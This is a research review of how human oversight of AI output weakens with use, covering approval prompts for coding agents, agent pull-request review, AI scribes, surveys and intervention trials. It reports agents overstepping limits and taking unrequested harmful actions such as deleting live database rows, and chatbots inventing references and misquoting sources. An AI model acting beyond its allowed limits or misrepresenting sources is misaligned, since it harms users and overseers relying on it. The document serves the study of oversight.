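A standing permission is based on the user's past experience with an agent, but it also covers commands unlike any the user has seen. It stops the prompts that might have shown the user that the agent was doing something new. A user with a broad rule may never see the command that causes damage, whereas an analyst who skims her summaries at least has each one in front of her.

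### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also reports an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people catch. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

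In total, 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. However, Anthropic had acknowledged elsewhere that replacing careful manual approval with such a reviewer is arguably a step backwards.

Long sessions explain only a small part of this result. Of the testers who saw the command early, before they had much time to grow tired or complacent, 17 percent caught it. If all 1,053 testers had done as well, about 36 more would have refused the command.

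The fall from 17 to 5 percent is also a comparison between different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a randomly chosen point. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts before it may have been the fastest clickers, who might have missed it at the start as well.

The experiment also does not show how many testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it. The first Berlin experiment included a group without an aid, whose results showed that the final fault was not especially hard to identify. Here, a group of testers told to look for dangerous commands would have shown how hard the danger was to recognise.

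The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be at work, because careful reading took time and they had no files of their own to lose. But knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers catch on their own machines, although they would have to catch far more than that for their checking to be reliable.

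Some evidence from outside the company suggests that people approve actions they should refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped its limits, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

Harmful actions also get past manual approval in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those in which people approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. This rate applies only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many such actions users refused, so the share they caught is unknown.

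Anthropic's February publication describes experienced users as active monitors, while its August publication describes them as people who may click through prompts by reflex. Both descriptions can be true, because people may ignore the prompts while watching the agent's progress. But both also support the company's case for asking users to approve fewer actions, so evidence from others is especially valuable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he asks for more independent confirmation that the new system can resist instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads.

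### Why people stop reading prompts

Trust could explain why people pay less attention to approval prompts, and a long run of harmless ones could justify some of that trust. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57 percent of 107 software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. But neither of Anthropic's data sets measures trust, so they can't show that users approved more because they trusted more.

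A survey of 203 developers suggests that knowing about the risks of AI agents doesn't make people check approval prompts more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type this way, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

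*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that reading and approving each request "really is exhausting", and another said there were too many requests to go through. Fatigue can make someone approve an action even if they don't trust the agent.

Habit differs slightly from fatigue, because a person who has clicked "yes" hundreds of times may do it automatically even when rested. About a third of the practitioners in the survey said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. Sleep should reduce fatigue but not habit, and an unusual-looking prompt should interrupt habit. Anthropic's published averages can't be used to test either prediction, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent could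 reflect fatigue, habit, growing trust or impatience to finish.

Low stakes can also make careless approval sensible. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 82 percent were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But low stakes can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues surveyed 65 developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed. These developers reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

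Some users may skip the prompts because they intend to check the finished code. Checking the code lets them find and undo bad changes to it, but it won't reveal an action that leaves no mark there, such as sending a password to another computer. Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 percent, which is not significantly different.

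Better models could explain some of the change over months, but Anthropic's February study offers some evidence that they weren't the only cause. The very longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Better models can't explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, because the planted command was clearly dangerous whatever the model's quality.

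The rise in automatic approval might not reflect any change in individual users. People who are wary of the agent may stop using it or use it less, leaving a higher share of trusting people among those with many sessions. The February figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five a day.

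The share of people using automatic approval could double from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their habits. This would happen if some people always used it, the rest never did, and those who always did were about 2.7 times as likely as the rest to reach 750 sessions. That is plausible, because automatic approval makes it easier to run many sessions. The gradual departure of wary users would produce a curve similar to the gradual rise that Anthropic describes as a sign of accumulating trust. Following the same people over time would distinguish between the two explanations.

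### The same reviewers over seven months

Code review provides records of how people supervise AI agents. Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it, comments on it and approves it or asks for changes. AI agents now submit pull requests too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public projects during 2025.

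These reviewers approved 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests in the first half of their records and 36.8 percent in the second half. The approval rate rose for about half of them and fell for 28 percent. The comparison follows the same people throughout, so the increase can't be due to wary reviewers leaving. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

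Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust does. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument is weak, because someone with good evidence that errors are rarer can reasonably inspect less. Comments are also a doubtful measure of inspection, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to change. Better code would therefore get more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line.

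Other parts of the data suggest that better code doesn't fully explain the rise in approvals. The rise was more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date. If improvements in the agents were the main cause, the date should matter more. The median wait before a reviewer got to a pull request also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog.

On the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of those from agents rose. This suggests that reviewers' attitude towards agents in particular changed, or that the quality of agents' submissions changed relative to people's. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't tell whether reviewers let more errors through.

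### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026, and includes some measures of what happened after review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

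| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50 percent | About 50 percent |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 percent | 84 percent |

People did more reviewing in total but covered a smaller share of the work. If the percentages and the volume start from the same period, the number of pull requests that received a person's written comments rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

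Trust in AI doesn't seem to have been the main cause. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labeled "AI-created" were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they received about 9 percent more human comments. Reviewers seem to have had too much work. Late in the period, the company also began to send some pull requests through automated review and approval, so reviewers who followed that policy were not being complacent.

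*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider set of records, from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per line also fell for all types of pull request, and those without detectable AI use ended up with about as few comments as those with it. Workload or changing review practices explain this pattern more easily than growing trust in AI alone.

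At the company He and colleagues studied, known errors didn't rise as human review fell. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change because it had caused a problem declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code.

This evidence is encouraging, but it can't show that errors stayed level. Developers undo a change only if someone notices the problem, and people who read less code may notice fewer problems. Neither measure captures a security flaw that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch, in which case the drop in human checking did little harm. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and these measures can't support a stronger conclusion.

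### Doctors' edits to AI-written notes

Doctors who use an *AI scribe* have a similar reviewing task. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor can edit before adding it to the patient's record. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) analysed records from a large American health network as it introduced a scribe called Abridge. Their sample included 1,868 physicians.

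The physicians accepted about 80 to 90 percent of the AI-written text unchanged throughout, and they relied on it more with experience. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep an AI-written note after two to five months than in their first month, and about 12 points more likely after six to twelve months. Over time, they also accepted a larger share of the text unchanged and rated the notes slightly higher.

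The same records show more experience, a better opinion of the output and less correction, which is close to the sequence in the original worry. But the drafts may also have improved. Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians learned to structure their conversations to suit the scribe, and a doctor who has learned to state doses aloud, for example, will have fewer of them to correct.

Edits also reveal little about how carefully a doctor read the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 notes unedited. When physicians assessed 356 drafts for errors, they had no concerns about 68 percent of them, so every unedited note could have been one that needed no editing. The average share of words changed ranged from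 1.9 percent to 69.3 percent across physicians, which probably reflects taste as well as care.

In the same assessment, physicians found that 5.3 percent of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Omissions were the most common problem, found in 18 percent of drafts. In Park and colleagues' experiment, omissions were also the errors that readers of AI reasoning had the most trouble noticing. Having been in the room helps a doctor notice them, but it helps less if the doctor reviews the note hours later, after seeing a dozen other patients. Because the physicians could report only the errors they noticed, the true rates may be higher.

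None of these figures shows whether more errors reached patients' records as doctors edited less. The Davis pilot measured errors in drafts before correction, and it lasted only two months. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, reports that studies of scribes in use have focused on time saved and doctors' workload, and have not measured whether doctors catch the errors in AI-written notes.

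An audit could fill this gap by comparing a random sample of signed notes with transcripts of the consultations, early in a doctor's use of the scribe and again a year later. It would have to begin promptly, because in the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the recordings and transcripts are available for only 30 days.

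## What users say about their trust and their checking

Records of approvals and edits show what people did with an AI's output, but not how much they trusted it. Researchers can ask about both in a survey. Three recent surveys seem to have conflicting results on whether people who trust AI more check it less.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real tasks, said whether they had thought critically during each one, and rated their confidence in the AI from 1 to 5. They reported critical thinking in 59 percent of the 936 usable examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, so a worker with a 60 percent chance of reporting it at one rating would have about a 43 percent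 chance at a rating one point higher.

For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely, and those who used it more routinely reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand their coursework.

For *Verification Without Distrust*, Aung Pyae asked 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, about their trust and their checking. The correlation between the two was 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

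| Survey | What it asked about trust | What it asked about checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?" | Whether the person had thought critically during that task | More confidence went with less critical thinking |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Four questions about trust in generative AI | Questions about reflection, critical thinking and understanding in coursework | More trust went with more use, and more use with less engagement |
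| *Verification Without Distrust* | "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" | "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it" | No detectable link |

Only Pyae asked directly about verification. Lee and colleagues asked workers about critical thinking, and the workers also counted setting a goal, improving a prompt or changing the tone of an email. Someone who answered "yes" might therefore not have checked any facts. But much of what the workers described was verification. For example, 114 people mentioned comparing the AI's answer with an outside source.

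The student survey is the least relevant, because its questions about thinking habits covered coursework in general. A student who seldom reflects on lectures might still look up every reference a chatbot provides. Some of the survey's published figures also contain errors. The estimated link from trust through use to reflection is −0.39, which falls outside its printed confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45. The survey is therefore weak evidence on whether trust makes people check AI output less.

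### Trust in general and trust on one task

The other two surveys could both be right, because Pyae asked about chatbots in general and Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks. Suppose the analyst rates her trust in the assistant at 5 for totals and 3 for product lines, and checks 10 percent of the totals and 50 percent of the product lines. A warier colleague rates his trust at 4 and 2 but checks the same shares. Each of them checks less where they trust more. But if they were asked only about their overall trust and checking, she would report more trust than he would and the same amount of checking, so trust and checking would seem unrelated.

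Lee and colleagues also measured general trust, using six questions, and found almost no association with critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.01, compared with −0.69 for confidence in the AI on the task). This may not support Pyae's result as much as it appears to, because the model held task confidence constant and would therefore hide any effect that general trust has by making people more confident about each task. Lee and colleagues suggest that task confidence may already account for whatever general trust would have explained. Running the model again without task confidence would give a fairer comparison with Pyae's survey.

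In Lee and colleagues' data, workers with more general trust in AI were more likely to say that it had reduced the effort of evaluating and quality-checking. That could mean they checked less, or that the AI made checking easier. The researchers warn that some participants confused less effort on the task with less effort on critical thinking.

### Five respondents and a small correlation

Pyae's correlation between trust and checking changes noticeably, to −0.12 (interval −0.28 to 0.04), without five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" every time reports both high trust and frequent checking, which pushes the correlation upwards.

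Pyae treats this as confirming the original result, since a correlation of −0.12 is still not statistically significant. The relationship would also be weak, with trust accounting for about 1.4 percent of the variation in reported checking. But the survey was too small to rule out a weak relationship. If the true correlation were −0.15, a survey of this size would detect it less than half the time.

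A milder tendency to agree with statements could also affect the remaining answers. In the full sample, people who trusted the chatbot more were slightly more likely to say that they refined its answers, corrected it and preferred to approve its actions. This pattern may be partly real, but a habit of agreeing would also produce it and could hide a small negative link between trust and checking.

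Measuring trust and checking with one question each adds random error, which pushes the observed correlation towards zero. If each question had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no random error, an observed correlation of −0.12 would mean a true one of about −0.20. The original 0.01 would become only 0.02, so random error alone can't explain why it is so close to zero. The survey is good evidence against a strong link between general trust and reported checking among people like its respondents, but not against a modest one.

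### Habit, sample and flattering answers

Pyae argues that people check a chatbot's answers out of habit, whether or not they trust it. One participant wrote that they usually trusted the answers if they had given the chatbot all the necessary data, then added, "However, i always check the response." When asked what they always verified, 68 percent of participants chose factual content, 52 percent numbers and 37 percent creative ideas.

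Participants may have answered this way because they habitually check facts, or because they check where they expect errors or where an error would matter. Habit can't fully explain everyone's answers, because about one in ten participants disagreed that they double-checked before acting.

Differences between the samples probably don't explain much of the conflict. Pyae's participants were mostly young people with technical backgrounds, and 70 percent were students. Lee and colleagues' participants were also mostly young, with 72 percent under 35, and both groups used AI regularly. Both surveys largely missed people who distrust AI so much that they avoid it, which would tend to weaken any link between trust and checking.

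People may also exaggerate how much they check. Two-thirds of Pyae's participants said they double-checked, whereas people in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about self-reports of checking.

If everyone exaggerated their checking equally, average reported checking would be too high, but its correlation with trust would stay the same. A negative correlation would disappear only if people who trusted the chatbot more also exaggerated more, perhaps because they didn't want to seem gullible. People may find it easier to admit that they didn't think critically about one task than to say they generally don't check. Lee and colleagues' participants reported no critical thinking in 41 percent of their examples. None of the three surveys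 compared people's answers with records of what they did, so the effect of exaggeration on their results is unknown.

### High trust after a short session

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked about trust in AI output that nobody had checked further. They built a tool that helps researchers find and analyse papers and write a literature review. The user has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and approve the final report, but can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation.

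After about 15 minutes with the tool, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Nineteen gave a low rating, 22 a neutral one and 22 a high one. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to report more trust (correlation of 0.30).

Someone who gave a high rating might still check. "Additional" could mean any checking, or only checking beyond what the checkpoints required. About 70 percent of participants also said they would prefer more opportunities to intervene manually, so at least some of those who gave high ratings must have wanted more control.

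The source of the trust is also unclear. Fifteen minutes is too short to complete a literature review or learn how often the tool makes mistakes, so participants may have brought their trust with them from using other chatbots. Islam and colleagues didn't ask about trust beforehand or test a version without checkpoints, so they can't say whether or how the checkpoints affected trust. They also didn't measure the accuracy of the summaries, so the 22 people who gave high ratings may have been right.

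### Why people check and why they don't

Lee and colleagues asked 319 workers why they had thought critically, and 116 mentioned avoiding harm. A pharmacist who used ChatGPT to write up her professional training said she double-checked because a mistake could lead to suspension. Another 74 wanted to improve the quality of their work, and 13 wanted to learn.

83 people gave trust in or reliance on the AI as a reason for not thinking critically. One said that ChatGPT usually gives good answers to straightforward factual questions. This is close to the original worry that good answers lead people to trust the AI and then check it less, although people aren't always right about why they did something. Relying on the AI may also have been sensible if the questions really were straightforward.

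Many people gave reasons for not checking that were unrelated to trust. Fifty-five thought the task was trivial, 44 lacked time and 11 said checking wasn't their job. A sales representative with a daily quota said there wasn't much time to think about the results. Another 58 found it hard to inspect the answer, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. Changing these people's trust might have little effect on how much they check.

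Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers deciding whether to check a language model's output. They asked the participants to think aloud while spending half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with a language model. The participants knew the study was about how they looked for information, but not that it was about verification, so they had less reason to do extra checking for the observers' benefit.

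Nine of them said they didn't trust language models, yet all of them used one. They tended to check when something clashed with what they already knew, when the wording didn't sound like the source, or when the answer made a bold claim without a reference. This kind of checking depends on the reader noticing something odd. One researcher who came across an unfamiliar term thought it might be useful because it was new, and didn't look it up.

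Some participants knowingly let errors pass. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model but decided the error didn't matter for her purpose. She did check where a paper's data came from, because that was central to her task. Her choices roughly match the decision rule for checking.

Six participants put off checking until they were ready to use the information in their own work. That saves effort on material they later discard. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that the check may never happen, and that the researcher may meanwhile come to think of the claim as something they know.

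### How people check, and how well it works

When the academics did check, they often had trouble. One asked a model for sources three times and got invented references and the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Others followed links to a missing page or the wrong one. Some searched a paper for a claim but couldn't find it because the model had reworded it. Another rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, although he distrusted the chatbot that had suggested the paper.

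Several participants said they compared answers from different language models. Agreement between two models is some evidence that an answer is right, but both may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. One participant used a better method to check a formula, asking ChatGPT for a worked example and then calculating the values himself in a programming environment.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) gives a larger picture of the checks people choose. In a 2025 survey, researchers who write code, mostly at American universities, described one occasion when they had used AI and answered the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of the 527 accounts.

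| How researchers said they checked | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8 percent |
| Inspected the output | 22.5 percent |
| Read the code | 19.4 percent |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2 percent |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9 percent |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5 percent |
| Used automated tests | 2.8 percent |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0 percent |

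Running code catches mistakes that make it crash, but code that runs can still produce a wrong number. If the analyst's assistant wrote a program to combine the branches' spreadsheets, the program could leave out the online orders and finish without an error message. Of the 121 accounts of preparing data, where such mistakes are easy to make, 26 mentioned no check other than running the code. One researcher did much better by making two small data files with obvious right answers and running the code on them.

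A quick look is enough for some tasks, such as checking that a chart has the blue bars the user asked for, so O'Brien and colleagues don't conclude that scientists check too little. Their figures are also minimums, because someone who wrote "I ran it" may have compared the output with what they expected without mentioning it.

Researchers' confidence in their own ability to evaluate the output was not detectably related to how many checks they reported (r = 0.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI tool (r = 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (r = 0.30). If the analyst says she is sure she would spot a mistake, she may partly be expressing her trust in the assistant. A manager who wants to know how well she checks would learn more by asking what she did to check the last summary.

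Neither study measured how many errors people caught. The academics' difficulties show how checks can fail, but not how often. The scientific programmers described what they did, but nobody tested whether the code they accepted was correct.

### Which came first?

People answered each of these surveys only once, so the results can't show whether earlier checking led to more trust or less checking later. Suppose two analysts both report high trust and little checking. One carefully checked fifty summaries, found no errors and then cut back. The other has never checked and trusts the assistant because she has never seen it make a mistake. They would give the same answers, even though only the first analyst has evidence for her trust.

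The negative link that Lee and colleagues found between confidence and critical thinking could have several explanations. Confidence may lead people to think less critically. Thinking less critically may also keep confidence high, because people notice fewer errors. Park and colleagues found that flawed reasoning lowers trust mainly when readers notice the flaw. Or the task may be easy, which gives people good reason to be confident and little reason to check. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have shown which explanation is right.

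Choudhuri and colleagues assume in their model that trust leads to routine use, which then weakens students' thinking habits. But students who dislike reflecting on their work may turn to AI more often and come to trust it through use. Either process would produce similar correlations in a single survey.

A correlation near zero is just as ambiguous. If successful checks raise trust, people who check more should trust more, but if trust reduces checking, people who trust more should check less. Pyae's result could mean that neither effect exists, or that both exist and roughly cancel out.

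Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed one case in which a user seemed to trust ChatGPT more after a check and then checked less. A researcher who had received inaccurate quotations in the past checked one that ChatGPT gave her from a paper. She found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph, decided the quotation was correct and didn't check the next two. They say this successful check induced a "state of trust".

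She had also left the quotation before the one she checked unverified, so she might have skipped the later ones anyway. The check was also less successful than she thought. If ChatGPT had presented the two parts as one continuous quotation, it had misquoted the paper, and her trust rose after a check that should have lowered it.

To find out how common this is, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, asking briefly about their trust on particular tasks and recording what they open and test. Lee and colleagues suggest that AI companies could collect such data by combining usage records with short questionnaires inside their tools. The data would show whether people tend to check less after their trust rises, or trust more after their checking falls. Researchers would also have to check a sample of the AI's output to tell whether the drop in checking was justified.

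## Trials of ways to keep people checking

In Lee and colleagues' survey, workers cited trust in the AI, lack of time and difficulty inspecting the answer as reasons for not thinking critically. A remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, a warning about errors might lower the analyst's trust in her assistant, but it won't give her more time at the end of the month.

A remedy should make people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones, and it should prevent enough errors to justify the time it takes. A trial that reports only average accuracy, or only how much people trust the system, can't show whether a remedy does this.

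### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and was right three-quarters of the time. One design had people decide before they saw the suggestion and then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion immediately.

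| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 percent | 49 percent | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56 percent | 8 percent | 64 percent |
| Forcing function | 57 percent | 27 percent | 48 percent |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed by 16 percentage points, but accuracy across all questions hardly changed. The figures imply that people also followed fewer right suggestions, about 67 percent with forcing compared with 72 percent without it. Forcing therefore seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but right suggestions were three times as common, so the small loss on those offset most of the gain. Forcing would be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

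The improvement was clear only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking. People also found the forcing designs more complex to use. The study took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people who faced a 30-second wait every day would keep using the wait to think.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, compared ways to get people to examine an AI's plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, and a third did both. A control group did neither.

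According to the abstract, the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In the results, people who answered them accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions. The trial therefore leaves open whether either set of questions works better than none.

Even that comparison is shaky. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the assumptions questions drove impatient people away, those who stayed would have been more careful to begin with. One adjusted analysis also gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, the opposite of the raw averages. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful than the assumptions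 questions, so a company that relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective type.

Plans may not be where people most need this help, since Claude Code users already reject far more plans than action prompts.

### Highlighting likely errors

Forcing functions give people a reason to stop but don't tell them where to look. Researchers from MIT and the consulting company Accenture tried highlighting text to show people where to check. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes their field experiment, in which Accenture's research staff had 70 hours to write two company profiles using text from ChatGPT. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) gives the number of participants as 140. One group saw likely errors highlighted in the text and missing information listed below it. A second group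 also saw highlights on text that was probably correct, and a third saw no highlights.

The highlights helped most with omissions. People without highlights detected 17 percent of the omissions. Those who saw only errors and omissions highlighted detected 54 percent, and those who also saw correct text highlighted detected 48 percent. People without highlights also missed 31 percent more errors in the first profile and 10 percent more in the second.

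Marking only errors and omissions did not significantly increase the time people took. Marking correct text as well added 43 percent to the time for the first profile and 61 percent for the second, with no sign of better detection.

These results show what good highlights could do, but a real product may achieve much less. The tool was hypothetical, and people helped produce the highlights. Software would have to find the errors itself, and if it could do that reliably, it could correct many of them before anyone saw the text.

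Highlights could also make people less careful with everything else. If the analyst's assistant marked two doubtful figures in a summary, she might assume the unmarked total was right. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, which could have tested this, but the article doesn't separately report how often people caught those errors.

The benefit may have been smaller in the second profile because the effect was fading, or only because the errors were different. People in all three groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. They may therefore have learned to respond to the highlights without learning to find errors, in which case the benefit would end when the highlights were removed. The highlights also had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted such tools, so checking can be improved without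 lowering trust.

### Stepping in when trust is high

Interrupting people on every output wastes time when the output is right. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried interrupting people only when their trust was very high. Participants answered 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

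Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rated their trust before each decision, which is an advantage over surveys that ask about both at once. But Srinivasan and Thomason pooled decisions from different people, so the difference could be due to some people being both more trusting and more willing to change their minds.

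Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI give one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever a participant's trust rose above 8. In those moments, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8 to 20 percent. A ten-second pause before people could accept the answer also helped in the one setting where the researchers tried it, even though it gave people no new information.

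Reasons for doubt worked less well when the AI gave them with every answer. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if it always gave these reasons than if it never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read the reasons less closely when they always appear. This is also a common complaint about approval prompts.

Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 other participants. The comparison is also not fully randomized, because it covers only moments when trust was high, and a remedy that changes people's trust also changes who is included. Everyone finished in one session and learned the right answer after every problem, which seldom happens at work.

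To use the method in a product, developers would need to know how much each user trusts the AI. Few people would rate their trust after every answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust well from users' behaviour alone.

High trust can also be justified. An assistant that interrupts users whenever their trust is high would treat an analyst who trusts it after fifty thorough checks the same as one who has never checked its work. It would do better to interrupt when trust exceeds what its record supports, but this would require an estimate of its reliability on the task at hand.

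### Accountability and payment

People who know what they should check may still not check it if they have little to lose. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that holding people accountable for accuracy made them rely less on an automated aid and make fewer commission errors.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran a more recent set of experiments that included financial incentives. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose details that the AI model in the study nearly always got wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants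 and in which the paid groups saw a reminder of these terms before every question.

| | Right answers | Declined to answer | Average requests for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28 percent | 32 percent | – |
| No AI, payment | 27 percent | 41 percent | – |
| AI available, no payment | 11 percent | 2 percent | 5.27 of 6 |
| AI available, payment | 16 percent | 8 percent | 4.53 of 6 |

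Payment made people ask the AI less often and answer correctly more often. It also made them more willing to admit they didn't know, though still far less willing than people without the AI. Under these terms, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. People with the AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

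They may have kept answering because they didn't suspect a problem. In the third experiment, people with the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 when paid and 76 when unpaid, compared with 38 and 30 for people without it. People have little reason to check an answer they already feel sure of, even when they are rewarded for accuracy.

The experiments don't show whether payment made people verify more, because Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked anything up. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would count as relying on it less. The AI was also extremely unreliable. If it had usually been right, the same payment might sensibly have made people use it more. Each person answered only six questions, so the results don't show whether a bonus would keep the analyst checking for a year.

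### Planted errors

In the Berlin experiments, people who had seen an aid fail during training later checked more thoroughly for that kind of failure. An employer could try to repeat that experience by occasionally planting errors in an AI's output and then telling people which ones they missed.

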